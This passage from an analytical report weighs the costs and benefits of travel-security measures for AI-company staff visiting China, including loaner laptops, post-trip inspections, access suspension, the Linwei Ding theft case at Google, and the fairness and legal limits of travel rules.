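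Her colleagues may get such messages too. Russian police searched Pivovarov's phone for the names of other activists, and hackers linked to Russia's security service later targeted at least one of them. Citizen Lab says the connection needs more investigation, but the possibility is a good reason to warn anyone whose name was on a copied device.

### Why a clean result proves little

The Intercept's *Snowden's New App Uses Your Smartphone to Physically Guard Your Laptop* (2017) quotes Joanna Rutkowska, who founded the security-focused operating system Qubes, as saying it was "virtually impossible to systematically check later" whether someone had compromised a laptop. Inspectors find only the kinds of tampering they look for, and copying data may leave no trace.

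Suppose, with invented figures, that someone tampers with devices on 2 percent of trips and that an inspection detects 30 percent of these cases, with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance of tampering only from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent.

The same problem makes it hard for an employer to judge its own travel programme. With these figures, a company that inspected the devices from 200 trips would have a 30 percent chance of finding nothing, even though it should expect four cases of tampering. If it found nothing, it couldn't tell whether its precautions had worked, its inspectors had missed something or nobody had tried. Lee thought the last explanation was the most likely for his own eight trips, because physical tampering is expensive and risky compared with sending a malicious email.

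Inspecting more devices would help a little, but inspections can't show whether a researcher gave away a confidential method over dinner. Even if a Chinese developer published a similar method a year later, the developer might have worked it out independently. The company can at least measure whether staff follow the rules, for example by counting how many devices come back on time and how many approaches travellers report.

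### Two endings to the Shanghai trip

In the first ending, nobody asks for the researcher's devices and she never loses sight of them. In the second, officials at the Shanghai airport stop her on the way home. She unlocks the laptop, and they take it into another room for 40 minutes, long enough to copy nearly the whole drive or to open its case.

| Step | Nothing happened | Officials held the laptop for 40 minutes |
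|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | No action | She calls the security team, and an administrator disables the temporary account |
| Monday morning | She hands everything in at the help desk | She gives the laptop, still switched off, directly to the security team |
| Debriefing | 20 minutes, at any time that day | An hour, before she gets her access back |
| Laptop | Quick comparison with the record, then a wipe, new firmware and a reinstall | Inspection if a specialist is available, then destruction |
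| Phone | Wipe and reset | The same, because it stayed in her pocket |
| Normal access | Back before lunch | Back that afternoon, unless the debriefing raises a concern |
| Watching her accounts | Three months | A year, with a warning to colleagues named on the laptop |

In the second ending, the company destroys the laptop even if the inspection finds nothing. The inspection is still useful because the company would learn from any evidence of tampering that officials were interested in its staff, and the next traveller might then stay at home. A company without a specialist can skip the inspection.

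The researcher can get her access back before the loaner is inspected, because her normal accounts were never on it. The debriefing is more likely to raise a concern. If she reports that an official pressed her to help later, the company might restore her access in stages while it works out how to protect her.

### How the return goes wrong

Travellers often want to keep files from the loaner, such as notes or photographs of a poster. Moving them to their usual laptop on a USB stick is quickest, but could carry malware past the quarantine. The University of Wollongong has its IT staff scan the files and help with the transfer. Because a scan can miss malware, an AI developer should open the files on an isolated computer and pass on only plain text or fresh images.

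The checks can miss a personal phone if the traveller took it against advice and it isn't on the IT team's list. That phone may hold work mail and the app that approves logins, so the debriefer should ask about it without threatening punishment. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *International Travel Guide* strongly recommends checking any personal or work computer that travelled and rebuilding it if necessary. The company can't insist on searching a private phone, but it can block work accounts on it until the owner resets or replaces it.

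Companies are probably most often tempted to restore access early. The researcher's manager needs her in a meeting on Monday morning, so the help desk unlocks her accounts while the loaner is still in her bag at home. She then has no reason to hurry to return it, and it ends up in a drawer. A month later, her usual laptop breaks before a video call, and she signs in on the loaner with her normal password. The company can prevent this if its system keeps her accounts locked until the IT team records both devices as returned.

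## What the precautions cost and what they buy

The researcher's four-day trip to Shanghai also takes up the time of an IT technician, a slide reviewer, an export lawyer and the colleague who reads her mail. Their time and her own lost working hours cost her employer far more than the laptop does.

### The cost of one trip

Several US universities lend travel laptops for free, which hides what the service costs. Stanford University IT gives staff a free kit for official trips to high-risk countries after a consultant meets each traveller to choose the hardware and apps. Colorado State University's *International Travel Loaner Laptop Program* asks travellers to collect the laptop three business days early so that staff can settle export questions. Staff wipe the laptop after the trip.

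Under the University of Nevada, Reno's *International Travel Laptop Program Loan Request*, loaner laptops are free and mandatory for China, but travellers pay for loss or damage. An AI developer shouldn't copy that charge, because someone who might have to pay for a laptop has a reason not to report that an official took it away for an hour.

The table uses $1,500 for a laptop, the most that Stony Brook University's *Student Laptop Loaner Program* charges for a lost one. The program isn't a travel scheme, so the figure is only a rough guide. The table adds $500 for a phone, and everything else in it is an assumption.

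| Item | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop and phone | $400 | $2,000 for the pair, spread over five trips |
| Security key, cables and travel SIM | $100 | The company throws them away afterwards |
| IT and security staff | $1,000 | 10 hours at $100, to prepare, check and wipe the devices and debrief her |
| Slide reviewer, export lawyer and the colleague who reads her mail | $750 | Five hours at $150 |
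| The researcher's own time | $2,750 | 11 hours at $250: three for the rehearsal, handovers and debriefing, and eight of evening work she can't do from the hotel |
| Total | $5,000 | |

An hourly cost of $250 comes to about $500,000 a year, and some AI researchers cost several times that. Even at $250 an hour, the traveler's time is more than half the total. Destroying the laptop after one trip adds only $1,200. A slow loaner that wastes five hours of the traveler's time costs $1,250, so the laptop is the wrong place to save money.

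If the company refuses the trip, it avoids these costs but loses the benefits of her going. Suppose she has a 1 in 20 chance of learning something that saves $500,000 of computing, and a 1 in 10 chance of meeting a future colleague worth $150,000 to the company. Those chances are worth $25,000 and $15,000 on average. Counting her annoyance at staying home as another $10,000, the refusal costs $50,000. These guesses are much weaker than the ones about IT hours, because most conferences produce no such benefit and a few lead to a hire or an idea worth millions.

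### When a precaution pays for itself

A precaution is worth buying if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Call the chance that a trip ends in a damaging compromise *p*, the size of the loss *L*, the share of the risk that the precaution removes *r* and its cost *C*. Without the precaution, the company loses *p × L* per trip on average. The precaution saves *p × L × r* of that, so it pays if:

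*p > C ÷ (L × r)*

A $5,000 loaner package that halves the risk of a compromise costing $100 million breaks even if that compromise would otherwise happen on 1 trip in 10,000 (5,000 ÷ 50,000,000). The package is worth buying if the company thinks the risk is higher than that.

Refusing the trip costs $50,000 and removes perhaps 95 percent of the risk. The rest remains because someone can still approach her at home. Compared with the loaner package, refusing costs $45,000 more and removes another 45 percentage points of the risk. The extra spending breaks even at 45,000 ÷ 45,000,000, or 1 trip in 1,000.

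A company that compared refusal only with doing nothing would put the break-even chance at about 1 in 1,900 and would refuse too many trips. At a chance of 1 in 1,500, for example, refusal costs $50,000 and saves about $63,000, a net gain of about $13,000. The loaner package costs $5,000 and saves about $33,000, a net gain of about $28,000, so it leaves the company about $15,000 better off than refusal would.

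The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Loaner package breaks even at | Refusal breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The package costs $10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| The package removes 25 percent of the risk | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| The loss is $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The loss is $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

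Doubling the cost of the package or halving its effect changes its threshold by a factor of two. The assumed loss can move the threshold much further because estimates of it vary so much. In the Xu Yanjun case, GE's figure for the information on one laptop was about 28 times the sentencing judge's.

For the researcher's recipe, $100 million is a reasonable starting point. If the recipe cuts the computing needed by three-quarters, a rival planning a $130 million training run would save about $98 million. Her employer might lose much less than the rival gains, or much more if the rival took its customers.

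The chance of a compromise is harder still to estimate. It depends on how often attackers target such a trip, how often they succeed and how often they can use what they get. Suppose a leading state-sponsored group targets 1 trip in 500, succeeds 70 percent of the time (the middle of the range from RAND's 2024 panel) and gets something damaging in a fifth of those cases. The chance of a damaging compromise is about 1 in 3,600 per trip. That is high enough to justify the loaner package but not to justify refusing the trip.

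If the group targets 1 trip in 100, the chance rises to about 1 in 700, and refusal is also worth the money. At 1 trip in 5,000, even the loaner package isn't. Whether a precaution is worth the money therefore depends mostly on how often foreign intelligence services target traveling AI staff, and nobody outside those services has a good figure.

### Three travellers

The average of 50 percent also covers people who differ widely. A server engineer may have credentials that give access to the model weights but know no valuable methods, a training specialist may know the methods but have no access to the weights, and an office manager may have neither. For the office manager, the loaner package costs $1,500 instead of $5,000, and a refused trip costs $10,000 instead of $50,000, because the office manager's hours cost less and no lawyer has to review slides. The percentages are assumptions.

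| Traveller | Possible loss | Risk the loaner package removes | Package breaks even at | Further risk that refusal removes | Refusal breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server engineer | $100 million | 85% | 1 in 17,000 | 10 points | 1 in 220 |
| Training specialist | $100 million | 20% | 1 in 4,000 | 75 points | 1 in 1,700 |
| Office manager | $5 million | 90% | 1 in 3,000 | 5 points | 1 in 30 |

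The precautions reduce risk most for the server engineer, because suspending his access means nobody can use him to reach the weights while he is away. The main remaining risk is that somebody recruits or threatens him during the trip and he copies the weights after he gets home.

Suspending the engineer's access takes about two hours of an administrator's time, and the engineer loses eight hours of evening work. At the rates above, that costs $2,200. If this step alone removes 70 percent of the risk, it breaks even when the risk is about 1 in 32,000. The rest of the package costs $2,800, removes another 15 percentage points, and breaks even at about 1 in 5,400. A company that can afford only one precaution should suspend his access and let him take an ordinary laptop with nothing on it.

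The same $5,000 loaner helps the training specialist much less, because it protects notebooks and code but not conversations. A briefing on how people might approach the specialist for information, plus a written agreement on which subjects are off limits, might cost $500. If these measures removed only 10 percent of the risk, they would break even at a 1 in 20,000 chance of a loss and be a better first purchase than the loaner. No trial has measured how well such briefings work, so the true figure could easily be higher or lower than 10 percent.

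Refusal makes no sense for the office manager on these figures. The loaner is harder to decide on, because it mainly protects the company's network from an infected laptop. Taking no laptop would cost even less.

With her access to the weights suspended, the researcher is in much the same position as the training specialist. The decision to let her travel depends on whether her chance of a damaging compromise is above or below roughly 1 in 1,700.

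### The theft at Google

The best-documented theft of AI technology from a US company involved two trips to China, but a loaner laptop would have stopped very little of it. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a private cloud account over nearly a year, starting in May 2022. He copied the text into the Notes app on his work MacBook, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. The department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* says this method evaded the software Google uses to detect such transfers.

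Three weeks after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and met investors there. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, which he presented to investors in Beijing that November, and Google did not know about either job.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time from China. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him within six days. He said he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Meanwhile a colleague was scanning Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at the office. Google learned of the Beijing presentation around 29 December, and only then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he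 was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google had several of the controls a travel programme needs. It told staff to report remote work from abroad, automatically limited network access for people travelling to China, and had an alarm for logins that didn't match a person's badge scans. Ding still uploaded files from China, perhaps because the limits relied partly on staff reporting their trips. A loaner laptop has the same weakness, because a company can't issue one for a trip it doesn't know about. Even if Ding had asked for one, it wouldn't have protected the more than 1,000 files already in his private account. David Zheng of GE also copied his files before he left.

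A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts but let the seven for theft of trade secrets stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Chhabria found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. The evidence showed only that Ding came to hope to "make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

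Ding, a former Google engineer, was sentenced to a year less one day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The court's restitution figure may be a poor measure of the loss in the formula. Restitution repays losses that a victim can prove, which may have little to do with what the technology would be worth to a competitor. If that figure were used, the loaner package would break even at about 1 trip in 19, and hardly any company would buy it.

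If the judge is right, the case is stronger evidence of the risk from insiders than of the risk from states. An employee who wanted to get rich used a note-taking app to evade the controls of one of the world's best-defended companies for a year and a half. Travel precautions mainly address the threat from state intelligence services.

### How much the silence proves

Ding's theft, the 2023 break-in at OpenAI and the 2026 incidents at Anthropic are among the best-known losses of AI technology, but as far as is publicly known, none involved stealing the technology from a traveller's device. The closest parallels come from other industries. Xu's colleagues, for example, copied data from visiting experts' devices in their hotel rooms. Such cases make it plausible that AI researchers face the same treatment, but they don't show that it has happened.

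Defenders of travel precautions reply that such thefts would rarely become public. Inspections often miss tampering, and a company that does find something has good reason to keep quiet. This is a fair reply, but it explains the lack of reports much better if thefts are rare than if they are common. Suppose, for illustration, that AI staff have made 5,000 trips to high-risk countries and that one device theft in ten becomes public. If thefts happened on 1 trip in 1,000, there would have been about five, and the chance that none became public would be about 61 percent. If they happened on 1 trip in 100, there would have been about 50, and that chance would be under 1 percent.

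A complete absence of reported cases would be strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 but only weak evidence against 1 in 1,000. The loaner package is worthwhile even at 1 in 10,000, a rate that the absence of reports can't rule out. Refusal is worthwhile at rates of about 1 in 1,000 or higher, where the missing evidence would make a real difference.

Supporters of the secrecy argument tend to overlook that companies also hide insider thefts and remote break-ins. Secrecy is therefore a reason to think that all kinds of theft are more common than they look, but not a reason to move money from other defences into travel security.

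### What RAND's experts disagreed about

The specialists whom RAND consulted about algorithmic insights had the same difficulty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture were highly controversial in the group. Both sides mostly accepted that strong security would do such harm and that it was needed to stop a capable state. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the harm for a particular company.

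They roughly agreed on the cost and on how much risk the measures remove. The study does not estimate the other parts of the formula, which are the size of the loss and the chance that anyone will try. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave both judgements to each company.

Views on advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding rooms against radio leaks, seem to have depended partly on background. Some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money, while people from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know of cases that the others don't, or they may have spent their careers in organisations under no pressure to ship a product.

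Protecting insights is particularly disruptive because it means restricting what people who know them can do, including conversations, remote work and travel, which affects nearly everybody every day. At the fifth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would keep the restrictions in force even when systems are down, and their measures include on-site living quarters. An employer would need to face a very large or very likely loss to justify that.

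The loss is also hard to agree on because the formula counts only what the employer loses. When a method for making AI cheaper spreads, its inventor is harmed, but people disagree about whether society is, and the RAND study takes no side. Someone who fears that stolen methods will help terrorists build weapons should enter a much larger loss than the company's accountants would, while someone who thinks general efficiency gains ought to spread would enter a smaller one.

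### Who bears the cost

The company loses something when it stops an employee from attending a conference, but almost nothing when it stops a family visit. The loss falls on the employee instead, and the formula leaves it out unless someone adds it. Many people could be affected. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a count in which 38 percent of the authors at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China.

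A rule about travel to China therefore mostly affects staff whose parents live there, however neutrally the company words it. It applies to them every Lunar New Year, while it may apply to their colleagues only once in five years, for a conference.

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by national origin in hiring, promotion and other conditions of work. Requiring only Chinese-born staff to attend a briefing would be an obvious problem. A rule that never mentions origin can also be unlawful if it disadvantages one group much more than others and the employer can't show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The act makes an exception for jobs with security requirements under a federal statute or executive order, but a private company's own travel policy wouldn't normally qualify.

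Rules based on a traveler's destination and access to sensitive information are the easiest to defend because they treat a training specialist born in Ohio the same as one born in Shanghai. The company should write down why each restriction is necessary before anyone complains. It should also be prepared to drop restrictions it can't explain, such as requiring a month's notice of travel from people who have nothing to protect.

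Export law, by contrast, may require employers to ask about nationality. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, US rules treat this as an export to the employee's home country. A Chinese citizen may therefore need an individual licence for work that a Canadian colleague can do without one. The answer belongs with the export lawyer, and a manager who used it to decide who may attend a conference would be going beyond the reason for asking.

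Just Security recommends vetting staff according to their access, with the strictest checks for the few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards. It points to a test in the arms-export rules that considers a person's "substantive contacts" with certain countries, not just their nationality. This is fairer than a ban by passport, but it still puts staff with family in those countries at a disadvantage. Regular travel there counts as a contact, so an engineer who visits their mother every year can fail the test.

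When a California employer hires an outside firm to check an employee, state law requires the employer to tell the employee in writing what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. One witness told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it describes. But the report may be the employee's only way to find out that the company has made a mistake, such as wrongly suspecting a cousin of being a spy.

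For personal trips, the cheapest precaution is to suspend the employee's access during the holiday, and it is also one of the least unfair. It takes the same two hours of an administrator's time, about $200, and the employee loses no working hours. If 300 staff visit family in China each year, the total is $60,000. The company could apply the same rule to everyone who goes on holiday to a high-risk country, whatever their reason for going.

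### Recruitment and scientific exchange

A travel policy can also drive away candidates without the company knowing. A strong candidate with parents in Chengdu may read the rules, ask a friend who works there and take a job elsewhere. If finding and training a replacement for one researcher costs $500,000, a policy that drives away one such person a year costs as much as 100 loaner packages. China is the main alternative for many of these researchers, and Just Security notes that China recruits them, along with leading researchers who have no ties to the country. If a strict policy in California pushes someone towards a Chinese competitor, it causes the transfer of knowledge it was meant to prevent.

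Loaner devices probably do little harm of this kind, since most people put up with an irritating laptop for four days. Refusals are more damaging, particularly if the company gives no reasons or makes exceptions for executives.

US developers also have things to learn in China. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to show how better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Public reports suggest that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models rivalled leading US systems on several tests with about a tenth of the computing. Papers usually leave out the ideas a team tried and abandoned, but a visiting researcher might hear about them from the Chinese teams.

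But this benefit is easy to exaggerate. Anyone can read DeepSeek's technical reports on both models at home. China's travel controls on its AI staff also give those who know the unpublished details good reason not to share them. If everyone at the dinner follows the rules, both sides learn only what they could have read online and get a better idea of whom to ask about it. Knowing whom to ask has some value for a young researcher who knows nobody in the field there, but much less for someone who already emails many of the speakers.

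### The same money spent at home

If 100 staff a year travel with the full package, the company spends $500,000, roughly what it might pay for two security engineers. Those engineers could watch for unusual downloads and remove access that people no longer need. If they reduced the risk of an insider stealing something worth $100 million by 30 percent, hiring them would break even when the chance of such a theft was 1 in 60 per year. The travel packages break even at 1 in 10,000 per trip, or about 1 in 100 per year across 100 trips.

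The two options are close enough that the choice depends on which theft is more likely. On these figures, the engineers are better value if insider theft is at least 1.7 times as likely in a year as a compromise on one of the 100 trips. Ding's case makes that easy to believe for a company with thousands of staff, but it is harder to believe for a start-up of 30 people who all know the same secret and fly to the same conferences.

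Some of the security work at home should come first, whatever the figures. The experts in the RAND study judged several kinds of attack feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking staff. An amateur has little chance of getting into a hotel room in Shanghai, but anyone with an internet connection can exploit passwords that a company leaves in its shared code. Sending staff abroad with clean laptops doesn't protect those passwords.

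Controls at home also work when nobody is travelling. Ding got Google's files into his notes by copying text between programs, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit at their third level. The same limits would leave less on a laptop for a thief in a hotel to find. A company that can suspend someone's access in a few minutes can do so as easily when a phone is stolen in San Francisco as when an employee travels to China.

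These controls can be much more expensive than they look, though, because they affect people who never travel. Suppose dividing research into compartments slows 500 researchers by 1 percent. If each researcher costs the company $500,000 a year, the company loses $2.5 million a year, as much as 500 loaner packages cost.
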